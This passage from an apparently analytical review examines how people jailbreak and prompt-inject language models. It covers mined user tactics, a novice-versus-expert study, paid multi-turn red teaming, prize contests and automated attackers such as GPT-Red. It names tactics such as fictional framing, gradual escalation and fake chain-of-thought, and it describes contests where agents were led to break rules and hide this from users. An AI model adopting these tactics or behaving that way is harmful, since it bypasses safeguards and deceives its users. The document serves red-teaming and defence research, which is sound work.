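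By 2025, copied prompts worked much less often. *PrompTrend* (2025), which monitored several platforms for new jailbreaks, reports success rates of 2.8% for those from Discord, 2.1% for those from Reddit and 1.3% for those from the code-sharing site GitHub. The fall from 69% in 2023 is not a measured trend, because the models, prompts and judging all differ, but those differences are not the most likely explanation for such a wide gap. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) similarly reports that in a pilot test in the spring of 2026, ChatGPT often refused requests that used well-known phrases from shared jailbreaks.

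Hussain then dropped those phrases and wrote 55 jailbreaks using strategies that had worked in the pilot. Of these, 40 produced substantial help with surveillance, as did 33 of 55 plain requests with no jailbreak. The two sets asked for different things, so the difference between them does not measure what the jailbreaks added. Still, developers seem to have dealt with the best-known wordings more thoroughly than with the underlying request.

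### What chat logs show that forums do not

Forums show only the jailbreaks that people chose to publish. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) instead looked for jailbreaks by users who had not been asked to attack anything. It searched LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two logs of about a million conversations each between chatbots and members of the public.

The researchers, at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere, began with single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged as harmful. Many of these were undisguised requests. To remove them, the team sent each prompt to a small model with light safety training and kept only those that drew a harmful reply, which left about 16,850. The team read about 200 of these and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then separated each underlying request in the full set from its disguise, labelled the tactics and proposed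 new ones where the 35 did not fit. A program merged tactics whose definitions had nearly the same meaning.

This process found 105,438 uses of a tactic and sorted them into 5,688 clusters. A typical prompt combined about six tactics. Some were tactics that researchers had not systematically recorded, such as opening with a content warning, blaming the model in advance for refusing, or presenting the harmful part as a joke. Users might not think of these as techniques worth posting because they are ordinary conversational habits.

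*WildTeaming at Scale* concludes that the logs contain a richer set of tactics than shared jailbreaks do. The same process found 510 clusters in 666 prompts from an earlier release of Shen's collection. The logs yielded 11 times as many clusters, but from 25 times as many prompts, and a larger sample will nearly always contain more kinds of tactics. The shared prompts also used slightly more tactics each (6.6, against 6.3). The novel examples are therefore better evidence for the conclusion than the totals.

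The variety of tactics was useful in attacks. The team had a language model combine randomly chosen tactics into new jailbreaks and compared the results with PAIR, an automated attack that revises its prompts based on the target's replies. Against a 2023 version of GPT-4, the two methods found at least one jailbreak for similar shares of harmful requests, 80% and 79%. The mined tactics were better at finding several different jailbreaks for the same request, which can let an attacker still succeed after a developer patches one wording. Averaged over goals of one to five distinct jailbreaks within 30 attempts, their success rate was 60%, compared with 45% for PAIR.

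Logs can also include people who would never visit a jailbreaking forum, and in principle they record every failed attempt. This study did not take full advantage of either. Its filter discarded prompts that failed against the small model, and it excluded multi-turn conversations, which can show how people react to a refusal. The study therefore shows which tactics people use but not how they arrive at them.

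### Pliny the Liberator

Most accounts in Shen's data posted only one jailbreak, but the anonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator has made a public career of jailbreaking, typically announcing success against a new model soon after its release. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-OSS, a pair of models that anyone can download. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) reproduces Pliny's announcement, which declared the model "liberated" and named methamphetamine, Molotov cocktails, the nerve agent VX and malware. Pliny added that the jailbreak had taken some tweaking.

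The name and the slogans present the aim of a jailbreak as setting a model free, whereas many of Inie's interviewees expressed worry about harm. Jailbreaking also brings recognition and work. *The man who breaks every AI in hours*, a profile on a personal blog, mentions its subject's place on TIME's 2025 list of influential people in AI, an unrestricted grant from the investor Marc Andreessen and short red-teaming contracts.

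An announcement like this shows at most that a model stopped refusing, not that its instructions were correct or went beyond what a search engine would find. The GPT-OSS jailbreak also mattered less than the slogans implied, because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to stop refusing. OpenAI had tested this risk by training a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and had concluded that even then it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk.

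Developers sometimes dispute jailbreak claims. In June 2026, Anthropic disputed Pliny's claim to have bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

In July 2026 Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak and decided not to publish it. Withholding a jailbreak keeps it from people who would misuse it, but also keeps the developer from patching it, as the users of "Anarchy" understood in 2023. Outsiders also cannot test it, and a few striking answers are not enough to show that a jailbreak is universal. Pliny could settle whether the claim is true by privately demonstrating the technique to the developer or an independent tester, but without such a demonstration the claim rests on Pliny's reputation.

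### How platforms and developers respond

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) finds that jailbreaks featured in 3.8% of posts on r/ChatGPT, the main Reddit forum for the chatbot, in March 2023, but in only 0.4% at the end of the period it covers. Much of the discussion may have moved to specialised forums such as r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues collected their data and more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025, according to PiunikaWeb (2025).

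The events around the ban involved altered images and had little to do with DAN. WIRED's *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* describes a post on the forum in which a user asked others to alter a photograph of a woman in a sari so that she wore a bikini, and another user did. After WIRED asked about the request and the fake image, Reddit removed both, citing its ban on intimate images made without consent. It cited a different rule, against breaking the site, for closing the forum. PiunikaWeb adds that the social network X was changing its terms at the same time to make jailbreaking a punishable offence.

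Developers treat jailbreakers both as rule-breakers and as a source of information. Science News Explores notes that jailbreaking violates chatbots' terms of use and that users can lose their accounts for it. A prompt that thousands of people copy is also good training material. *WildTeaming* used the tactics it mined to help build a public set of 262,000 training examples. Some are harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, included so that a model learns not to refuse them.

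*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a study whose funders include OpenAI and Google, makes more direct use of the fact that people copy jailbreaks. One of its two detectors separates the reusable part of a jailbreak from the harmful request inside it, then tests whether that part can get a model to comply with other harmful requests. This can catch jailbreaks that don't resemble earlier examples. The other detector retrains on its own judgments as jailbreaks change. With human labels for only the first month, it did as well over ten months of dated conversations as a detector that had human labels throughout.

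Closing a public forum makes shared jailbreaks harder to study. Shen and colleagues collected 225 of the jailbreaks in their study from r/ChatGPTJailbreak, where anyone could read them. Discord servers require an invitation, and even before the forum was banned, *PrompTrend* traced 43% of newly seen jailbreaks to Discord. If the forum's members moved there, newcomers will find it harder to copy their prompts, but developers will also see those prompts later.

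## A laboratory study of novices and experts

People who post a jailbreak rarely post their earlier failed attempts, but researchers can record both in a laboratory. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had 92 people attack the same model with the same goal, and saved the prompts and replies with timestamps. The paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at USENIX Security, a computer security conference. According to the abstract, people often succeeded regardless of their expertise in language models.

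### How the study worked

Yu and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media and word of mouth and asked them to rate their knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. They then chose 46 "novices", who had rated themselves 5 or lower, and 46 "experts", who had rated themselves 6 or higher. Few of the experts rated themselves 8 or above, so the group probably included few people as skilled as a professional red teamer. All 92 participants had used ChatGPT before. Most were 18 to 25, and nobody was over 45.

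Every participant had to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. The idea came from a 2023 case in which Chinese police arrested a man for allegedly spreading fake news written with ChatGPT. The researchers explained what a jailbreak is but showed no examples, because examples might have steered participants towards known techniques. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts.

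Participants worked alone, with no limit on time or attempts, and could stop whenever they wanted. They had to start a new conversation for each attempt, which kept earlier refusals from influencing later replies but ruled out escalating gradually over several turns. Participants suggested gradual escalation afterwards, and when the researchers briefly tried it, the model began refusing halfway through.

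An ethics board approved the experiment. The researchers warned participants that they might see offensive content, let them withdraw at any time and kept the records anonymous. They also reported the jailbreaks to the developers. Each participant received a $15 gift card, regardless of how well they did.

Human annotators graded the replies from 0 to 3: 0 for a refusal, 1 for a reply that neither refused nor gave useful information, 2 for a general answer and 3 for a detailed one. Yu and colleagues then calculated each person's highest score, which shows whether they ever got a good answer, and their total score. The total was also higher for people who found several jailbreaks or kept trying for longer.

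### From the direct question to a disguise

Of the 46 novices, 39 began by sending the forbidden question unchanged, compared with 11 of the 46 experts. GPT-3.5 refused every such request. Next, 21 novices made a small change, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, but this never worked either.

The attempts that succeeded gave the model a reason to help or placed the request in a fictional setting. Experts mostly borrowed these strategies, and forty-one of them imitated published jailbreaks, often reusing the same keywords and character names. Novices reinvented several of the same strategies with more variety, possibly because they knew fewer examples. One strategy that was new to the researchers presented the fake story as a way to protect someone from harm. Everyone who tried it got at least one detailed answer, but Yu and colleagues do not report how many people tried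 it.

Nine of the people with an AI assistant asked it to write the whole jailbreak, and it refused. It was more likely to help with a harmless-looking part of the job, such as rephrasing a draft. People with the assistant did not score significantly higher than people without it. This doesn't show that the assistant was useless, because the test statistic corresponds to a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, and a study of this size would miss a real difference that small more often than not.

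The paper gives these counts for whole groups and does not follow any one person from the first attempt to the last, so it is unclear how long people typically spent at each stage or how often they went back to an earlier idea.

### Attempts, time and giving up

The researchers had a time-stamped record of each session, but they don't report how many attempts people made or how long they took. Yu and colleagues later reused 766 failed prompts from the study, or just over eight per participant. The average number of attempts must have been higher, because that figure leaves out the successes.

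It is also hard to tell who gave up. The researchers deliberately didn't define when a participant was finished, so a person who stopped after getting a detailed story may have been satisfied, bored or out of ideas. Some novices had a highest score of 0 and clearly stopped without succeeding. They may have stopped too soon, since someone with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would still have a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row.

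The researchers say little about what the 766 failed prompts had in common, which could have shown where people go wrong. They ran the prompts through an automated attack that rewrote each one up to 100 times, and 729 eventually produced fake news. They describe the other 37, which are 5% of the failures, as simple prompts of one or two sentences from the stage when people were still asking more or less directly. The counts of opening moves also show that at least 71 failed attempts were direct questions or slight variations on them.

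The automated attack's 95% success rate suggests that many of the people whose prompts failed could have succeeded with more patience or better guesses about what to change. It doesn't mean that most of the failed prompts had nearly worked, since 100 rounds of rewriting can replace almost everything in a prompt.

### Why novices succeeded

Yu and colleagues' results show that expertise helped. Experts more often reached a score of 2 or 3, and they generally had higher totals. Inexperienced people could still succeed, but the abstract's statement that people often succeeded "regardless of their expertise" leaves out this difference.

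Participants rated their own expertise, so a modest expert could have ended up among the novices. But the two groups began very differently, which suggests that the ratings were at least partly accurate. A more serious problem is that all the novices knew ChatGPT, had volunteered for a study of jailbreaking and had just heard an explanation of it. The researchers based that explanation on a section of their paper that describes jailbreaks as hiding a harmful question in an innocent-looking context. The novices therefore already knew the main idea, which an ordinary user who meets a refusal has to think of alone.

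The model in the user study was also easy to jailbreak. Yu and colleagues separately tested 448 published jailbreaks, and GPT-4 resisted them much better than GPT-3.5 did. The participants' goal, misinformation, may have mattered just as much. Those tests covered six kinds of harmful request on three models, and misinformation was the easiest to obtain with every category of jailbreak. Depending on the category, the models failed to refuse 31% to 40% of the time for misinformation, but only 4% to 16% of the time for explicit content.

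The grading also made success easier because annotators rewarded detail. A detailed fake news story is usually usable, since it is invented anyway, whereas detailed instructions for making a weapon can still be useless. Some of the successful prompts were also requests for an example of fake news to help someone learn to recognise it. A teacher could sincerely make the same request, so it is debatable whether the model should have refused.

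The model, the goal and the grading probably explain much of the novices' success, but they cannot easily explain the gap between novices and experts, because both groups worked under the same conditions. The study is good evidence that people without special knowledge could turn a 2023 assistant's refusal into a detailed answer by rewording the request, but weak evidence of how often this would work with a more dangerous request or a better-defended model.

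In the leaderboard experiment by Timm and colleagues, the expert concentrated on a small set of jailbreak components that each raised the success rate, while the random combinations included many that had no effect or lowered it. Much of an expert's skill may therefore be knowing which components to leave out. Yu's experts needed less of this skill because they could start from published prompts.

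### Biased answers without a refusal

A Penn State press release, *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods*, makes a stronger claim about ordinary users. It describes a contest in which everyday users' strategies were supposedly "just as effective" as experts' technical ones at producing biased answers. *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing*, by Guo, Venkit and colleagues, reports that the contest ran for three weeks in late 2023. In it, 52 students and staff submitted 75 prompts, mostly for ChatGPT, and competed for prizes of up to $1,000.

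Unlike Yu's participants, most of the entrants did not need to disguise their requests, because the model had no reason to refuse them. One asked for ten love stories and noticed that none was about a gay couple. Another asked an image generator for academics winning awards at a computer science conference, and every academic in the picture was a man. The problem was in the content of the answers, and sometimes people could see it only by comparing several of them.

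Finding bias therefore takes a different skill. An interviewee with a master's degree in religious studies recommended asking about subjects one knows well, because one-sided answers are then easier to notice. Success is also harder to define. Most people can recognise a refusal, but they may disagree about whether an answer is biased, and the organisers left the definition to the entrants. Finding bias and jailbreaking do overlap. One interviewee found that an ordinary jailbreak, claiming a scholarly purpose, could get a model to write something it would otherwise have withheld.

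Guo and colleagues checked whether the biases were consistent by running 66 of the prompts, some reworded, 20 times on each of nine models from 2023 and 2024. They classed 53 prompts (80%) as reproducible, but the standard was lenient. For the 31 open-ended prompts, one biased answer from any of the nine models was enough. The other 35 prompts forced a choice between two options, and counted as reproducible if any model chose the same option more than 70% of the time. A model picking at random would do that in about 4% of cases, so the chance that at least one of nine such models would do it is about 32%.

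The comparison with technical attacks is weaker still. Guo and colleagues described the entrants' strategies as equally effective after comparing a list of them with a list of expert ones, but they did not test the expert attacks on the same models. The contest shows that people can find bias by asking plain questions, but not that such questions work as well as technical attacks, and it provides very little evidence about whether they would get past a refusal. The entrants also were not all technical outsiders, since at least five of the nine whom the researchers interviewed worked in or studied a computing field, including one cybersecurity student.

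### Studies of newer assistants

Research has since shifted heavily towards automated attacks. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, only 38 of which used human attackers. The exercises varied widely in required expertise, length and instructions. The instructions may affect the results. When Feffer and colleagues varied them for an AI attacker, instructions with examples were associated with more successful attacks, and instructions that defined the harm were associated with fewer. Nobody knows whether people would respond the same way, but Yu's participants received a definition without examples, while others have received ready-made templates.

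The participants in one of the closest recent studies had such templates. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities, a group that faces prejudice about its academic ability. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to get ChatGPT, Gemini or another current assistant to produce stereotypes about people like themselves. Together they made 82 attempts, each a whole conversation, with an average length of 6.7 turns. They judged 52 of the attempts successful, or about one for every 17 minutes of work.

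Kim and colleagues also describe how participants learned, which Yu's report leaves out. Most got stuck at first and kept returning to the templates. After their first success they improved quickly, often by keeping a framework that had worked and changing the role or the setting. Fourteen of the 20 wanted more time. The figures don't measure the success rate of jailbreaking, because participants graded their own conversations and an assistant might have legitimate reasons to write a scene with a prejudiced character.

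The work also substantially increased participants' distress. Five reacted so badly that the researchers recommended follow-up support, even though the team had excluded applicants who showed signs of trauma and had planned a meditation break. Yu's participants had faced a less personal task. Anyone who repeats the experiment with hateful or violent goals will need to protect participants with more than a warning and the right to leave.

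A contest in September 2025 produced better data on how long players take to succeed. The security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box built 11 challenges in which players had to trick a chatbot into revealing protected information or misjudging a case. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed the logs of 217 players who solved at least one challenge. Half of them had their first success within about 19 minutes of opening a challenge, while 11 took more than a day. The median underestimates the time for everyone who tried, because it excludes people who never solved a challenge.

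The logs also show where players stopped. Nearly all of the 217 players solved the easiest challenge, and 34% solved the hardest. Of the 170 who tried the hardest, 96 never solved it. Players who did well on the other challenges were much more likely to succeed. All 124 players who solved at least ten challenges in total tried the hardest, and 73 solved it. Of the other 93 players, only 46 tried it and one solved it. However, the organisers designed these chatbots as puzzles with a solution, and a deployed assistant may not have a solution that a player can find.

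In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biology experience access to leading models from mid-2025 for tasks that took up to 13 hours. Of those with access, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the safeguards. This suggests that safeguards rarely hindered this work, but not that novices had learned to defeat them. The researchers inferred the figure mainly by having AI models analyse what participants had written, and someone who did not mention a refusal may never have met one. The tasks were benchmark questions about biology, and the researchers did not design the study to test whether people could get around refusals. Some participants also had experience in writing prompts or evaluating models.

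Outside experiments, many people may try no more than once or twice to get past a refusal. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that when the chatbot said it couldn't do something, some students reworded the request and others left. One student lost only two turns before getting a useful answer. These refusals were about the chatbot's abilities rather than safety, so rewording broke no rule. People might give up sooner when an assistant tells them a request is harmful.

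Nobody seems to have repeated Yu's experiment on a current assistant, with a request that it reliably refuses and a published record of every attempt, including those of people who quit. It is therefore unknown how many ordinary users could still succeed, how long they would need, or whether better safeguards give experts a larger advantage. In the contest, weaker players almost never solved the hardest challenge, which suggests that they do. Timm and colleagues found the opposite across models: expert guidance typically helped most where the safeguards were weakest. Both could be right if expertise helps little when almost anyone can succeed, helps most at intermediate difficulty, and stops helping when even experts fail.

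## Paid experts compared with automated attacks

The experts in Yu's study were volunteers who had rated their own skill. Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, compared professionals with attack programs. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues commissioned red teamers, nearly all of whom had tested at least three leading language models before their release.

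### Scale AI's relay of attackers

The targets were four experimental defences, each applied to Llama 3 8B. RR and CYGNET disrupt the model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful output. LAT trains the model to respond safely despite disturbances to its activations, and DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through a reply. CYGNET is a closed product from the security company Gray Swan, and the other three are public. None of the four had a separate safety classifier, so they were easier targets than a well-defended commercial assistant.

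Li and colleagues took 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test collection whose subjects range from misinformation to chemical weapons. For each request, one red teamer had up to 30 minutes in a chat window and then rated the result as a failure, a partial success or a full success. After a partial success, a second red teamer started over without seeing the first conversation. A reviewer checked every claimed full success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third red teamer started again and a second reviewer checked that attempt. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged the jailbreaks the reviewers had approved, and only those it accepted counted.

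The success rates below are shares of the 240 requests. The pooled column counts a request if any of the programs succeeded on it.

| Defence | People | Programs, pooled | Best single program | Average time per human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% | 12.6 minutes |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% | 16.5 minutes |

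Li and colleagues ran six attack programs against the three public defences. For CYGNET, they took the automated attack results from an earlier paper, which may have used different settings, so that row is only a rough comparison. The times leave out every attack that would have taken more than half an hour.

Automated attacks sometimes broke RR and never broke CYGNET, but people broke CYGNET more often than RR. In a survey afterwards, red teamers explained that they had to start over once RR produced gibberish, but could often continue after CYGNET refused. This can't be the whole explanation, because LAT also rarely complied after refusing, and people still broke it on three quarters of the requests. The red teamers also complained about false positives. RR could produce gibberish in response to an innocent medical question, and one person said they would not want to use any of these models.

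Another experiment tested unlearning, which tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. The red teamers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to extract answers to 43 biology questions within 30 minutes, so Li and colleagues removed the time limit and stopped after a total of 240 hours of work. People recovered the answers to 11 more questions than the six automated attacks did together. Successful conversations took 20.5 minutes on average, so even 43 successes would have taken only about 15 hours. Most of the remaining time apparently went into failed attempts, which the 20.5-minute average excludes.

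### Whether the comparison was fair

The red teamers could hold a conversation, while each program had to fit its whole attack into one message. About 92% of the human successes on HarmBench took more than one turn. The red teamers therefore succeeded in a single turn on only about 6% of the requests, averaged over the four defences, which is no better than the programs did. They would presumably have done better in one turn if they had been trying to, but the study didn't test this. It also didn't include any automated multi-turn attacks. Li and colleagues left out one such attack, Crescendo, because its code was not yet public.

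The relay also helped the human red teamers. By the formula for repeated attempts, if three people each succeed independently on 35% of requests, at least one of them would succeed on 73%. The real benefit must have been smaller, because the second and third red teamers stepped in only after a partial success or a success that was rejected.

The programs also had some advantages. Two of the six could use the model's weights and gradients, which no red teamer could see, and pooling the results gave the programs several chances at each request. Li and colleagues say human red teaming is orders of magnitude more expensive, and they warn that their results don't prove people are better attackers. But the study does show that a defence can resist a whole set of single-message attacks and still fail within half an hour of conversation.

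### How researchers judge success

Li and colleagues counted an automated attack as successful only if GPT-4o marked the reply as harmful and a person agreed. GPT-4o alone would have overstated the attacks' success. When people rechecked the 464 replies it had marked as harmful, they found that it had often accepted incomplete answers, harmful text on an unrelated subject, and replies that merely repeated material from the request. It had missed no harmful replies among 100 that it had marked as harmless.

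GPT-4o was stricter than the reviewers on the human jailbreaks, rejecting between 6% and 12% of those they had approved, depending on the defence. Requiring both to approve a jailbreak makes the success rates for human attacks conservative, but it doesn't show which was right about the disputed cases.

An AI judge becomes less reliable when a program optimises its attacks for the judge's score. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with programs that revised their attacks in response to a score. One program raised its score through repetition alone, which exploited a tendency of language models and revealed nothing about the defence, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand. A person who jailbreaks a model for the answer has less reason to exploit a judge's mistakes, although a contestant paid per success might exploit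 them.

Graders can disagree so much that the choice of grader decides who wins. *RedTWIZ* (2025) describes one team's entry in a tournament where attack systems faced five defended models. A static analysis tool, which inspects code without running it, accounted for most of the accepted attacks against every defender. Human judges accepted far fewer and gave the team no points against one defender. The tool and the judges may have been looking for different faults, so the gap may not be purely a disagreement about the same replies.

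Even a complete answer can be worse than the one the model would have given without the jailbreak. The model may lose accuracy because it has to interpret a disguised request or keep up a fiction while it answers. One of Scale AI's red teamers noticed that a defended model sometimes gave false answers, and couldn't tell whether it was confused or lying. The biology experiment was better protected against this problem because its questions came from a multiple-choice test with known answers. The loss of accuracy seems to matter less for newer models. Zhu and colleagues concluded in 2026 that jailbroken frontier models retain their capabilities, so developers can't rely on a jailbreak to make the answer worse.

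### Prize contests

Public contests let anyone try to jailbreak a model, whereas Scale AI chose its attackers. Some developers run their own contests, as Anthropic did for its safety classifiers, while third parties can have the same attackers try many companies' models. Gray Swan has run the largest series of contests. *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024* (Dziemian) announced the first for September 2024, with $40,000 in bounties for breaking as many models as possible. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that some open models were jailbroken within minutes. He said models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually jailbreak them within about a day.

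The next large contest ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute as a partner. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by trying to make AI agents built on 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces. An AI judge first decided whether each attempt had succeeded, and contestants could appeal to human experts. Of about 1.8 million attempts, some 62,000 succeeded.

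Contestants succeeded in 3.4% of attempts. The average success rate per session, which may include many attempts, was 12.7%. Contestants got every model to commit every type of forbidden behaviour at least once, so the success rate by type of behaviour was 100%. The session rate combined two kinds of attack. Sessions succeeded 5.7% of the time when the contestant was the user, as in a jailbreak, and 27.1% of the time when the hostile text arrived through a document or another outside source.

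The organisers also offered $500 to each of the 20 people who found the most distinct cases of a model refusing a harmless request, according to Gray Swan's contest page, *Agent Red Teaming*. This gives some protection against a developer improving its score simply by making its model refuse more.

Later contests have concentrated on prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest with a $40,000 prize pool, in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. Success is easier to check here than in most jailbreaks. In most scenarios, a program verified that the agent had taken the forbidden action, and an AI judge scored whether the agent's final message hid this from the user. The message had to score above 7 out of 10 on every criterion. The organisers based this threshold on experience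 in earlier contests and did not test it on the new data.

Contestants succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts, or 3.2%. They could see the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and 12.8% of the attacks they submitted succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers hid the models' names to discourage people from choosing targets by reputation, but contestants could still switch to an easier model when their attacks failed. A few skilled people also had a large influence on the results.

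For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so contestants as a group neither ran out of successful attacks nor became noticeably better at finding them. Individuals may still have improved, because the totals would not show it if less skilled people were joining or becoming more active at the same time.

Nasr and colleagues ran their own contest, also on prompt injection, with over 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. Contestants beat every challenge. The paper counts five defences in its description of the contest, but a summary elsewhere marks eight as tested by people. An attack scored only if the agent also finished its legitimate task, but the paper's main results drop that requirement to hold people and programs to the same standard.

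The detailed results cover 30 pairings of a defence with a model, each with a comparison challenge in which the defence was switched off. In 17 of the 30, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defence on. This doesn't mean the defences helped attackers, because success rates in an open contest depend heavily on who takes part and where they spend their time. Nobody controlled how many people tried each version, how skilled they were or how much practice they had already had, and contestants didn't know where a defence might be active.

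Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform, the Arena, on October 20, 2026. Kahn reports that the opening contest offered $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, with new scenarios each week until November 2. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection, describes the targets as production agent harnesses, the software that companies build around a model. The rules require a person to drive each agent, and anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent is barred from future contests.

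Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results for another contest, held from November 16 to 27 with 24 models. Contestants' attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% of the time against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even at 0.3%, the chance of at least one success would exceed 50% by the 231st attempt if attempts were independent and equally likely to work. The Arena's 19 contests since 2024 have covered 147 models and paid out more than $1 million.

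### Whether people still lead

Nasr and colleagues also compared their contestants with a search program on 29 scenarios. The program, which could try up to 800 inputs per scenario, succeeded on 69%. Together, the contestants succeeded on all 29, but up to 500 people could attempt each scenario, while the program had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program.

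The same paper shows that RR, which Scale AI's six programs rarely broke, looked strong in 2024 mainly because those programs were weak. RR comes from the work that introduced a defence called Circuit Breakers. Nasr and colleagues broke that defence on 100% of HarmBench requests with a program that learned from its failures. The two tests used different criteria for success, though, and the newer program could use the model's internal probabilities.

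OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models. On a copy of the prompt injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people. During training, GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack succeeds, and the defending models earn one for resisting it and finishing their task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger attacks. OpenAI used about as much computing power to train it as for some of its largest training runs after pretraining.

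This comparison probably favours GPT-Red. OpenAI does not report how many attempts GPT-Red made, or how many people attacked GPT-5.1 and for how long. If the human figure comes from the original contest, the contestants divided their time among 13 models and had little reason to persist with a difficult one, while GPT-Red had trained against various models and could concentrate on a single target. Even so, a gap of 71 percentage points would be hard to explain by effort alone. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, reports that OpenAI refuses to release GPT-Red, so outsiders cannot repeat the test with equal budgets.

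It is less clear whether GPT-Red is more inventive than people. OpenAI had complained in an earlier article, *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, that automated attackers tended to repeat known strategies or come up with new ones that didn't work. It now credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a new class of attack, "fake chain-of-thought", which succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. But *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* had already listed "faux reasoning" among the common strategies of human contestants in spring 2025. Judging by the descriptions, the two are at least closely related. GPT-Red may have found its version independently and made it much more effective, which would still be useful to defenders.

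OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. That is a strong result against one attacker, but another may look for weaknesses elsewhere. OpenAI still uses human and third-party red teamers alongside GPT-Red.

The best automated attackers are probably now better than people at prompt injection when the scenario and goal are fixed in advance. The evidence for jailbreaking is weaker. GPT-Red's published comparison with people doesn't cover it, and a program that learns from rewards needs a reliable signal of success. An unauthorised payment is easy to detect, but a judge can mistake a plausible but useless answer to a chemistry question for a success, which trains the program in the wrong direction.

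People still supply many of the ideas that programs use, as the expert did in the experiment by Timm and colleagues. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares the same models by the cost of an attack, which is fairer than counting attempts. Attacks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each succeeded for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted them. At those prices, somebody with a good collection of human-made techniques needs little further human labour to defeat a weaker safeguard.

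### Testers' pay and strain

Most contestants work for a chance at a prize. Split equally, the prize money would have been about $86 per person in both the spring 2025 contest and the one with 464 entrants. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, it would have been at most $40 per person, and the winner received $8,000 of the $20,000. The sponsors of the two Gray Swan contests paid less than $5 in prizes per successful attack. In spring 2025, the first 50 newcomers to succeed won $100 each, and the ten people with the most successes could have their job applications to Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute fast-tracked.

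The work now demands more technical skill, because contestants must set up attacks on agents rather than just talk to a chatbot. The best performer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work. He said the Arena's community of about 15,000 would be shrinking if Gray Swan had not worked to keep it engaged. The company has added beginners' challenges and training certificates. It also runs private contests, sometimes with unprotected models, for vetted people who sign non-disclosure agreements.

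There is much less evidence about psychological strain. The average times that Li and colleagues report imply that Scale AI's red teamers spent about 170 hours on successful HarmBench conversations alone, with subjects that included harassment and chemical weapons. The survey covered how the defences compared and which tactics worked. Red teamers described tedium and frustration in their answers, but none of the questions were about distress, and the paper's ethics section is about data release and export law.

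Kim and colleagues' study of South Korean students remains better evidence of harm, but its task was brief and unusually personal. Paid testers face a wider range of material for much longer, and they might get used to it or be worn down by it. Researchers would need to follow the same testers for months to find out, and non-disclosure agreements could make that difficult.

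## Anthropic's bounties and public challenge on safety classifiers

Gray Swan's contests spread attackers across many companies' models. Anthropic has instead asked people to attack a single safeguard, its constitutional classifiers. Participants look for universal jailbreaks that get the model to reveal information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 paper on the first version, explains the focus on universal jailbreaks by describing the attacker Anthropic worries about most, who has no expert training, needs help with most steps of a long process, and cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible but wrong one. A jailbreak that works on one question in three would be of little use to such a person.

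### The first bounty

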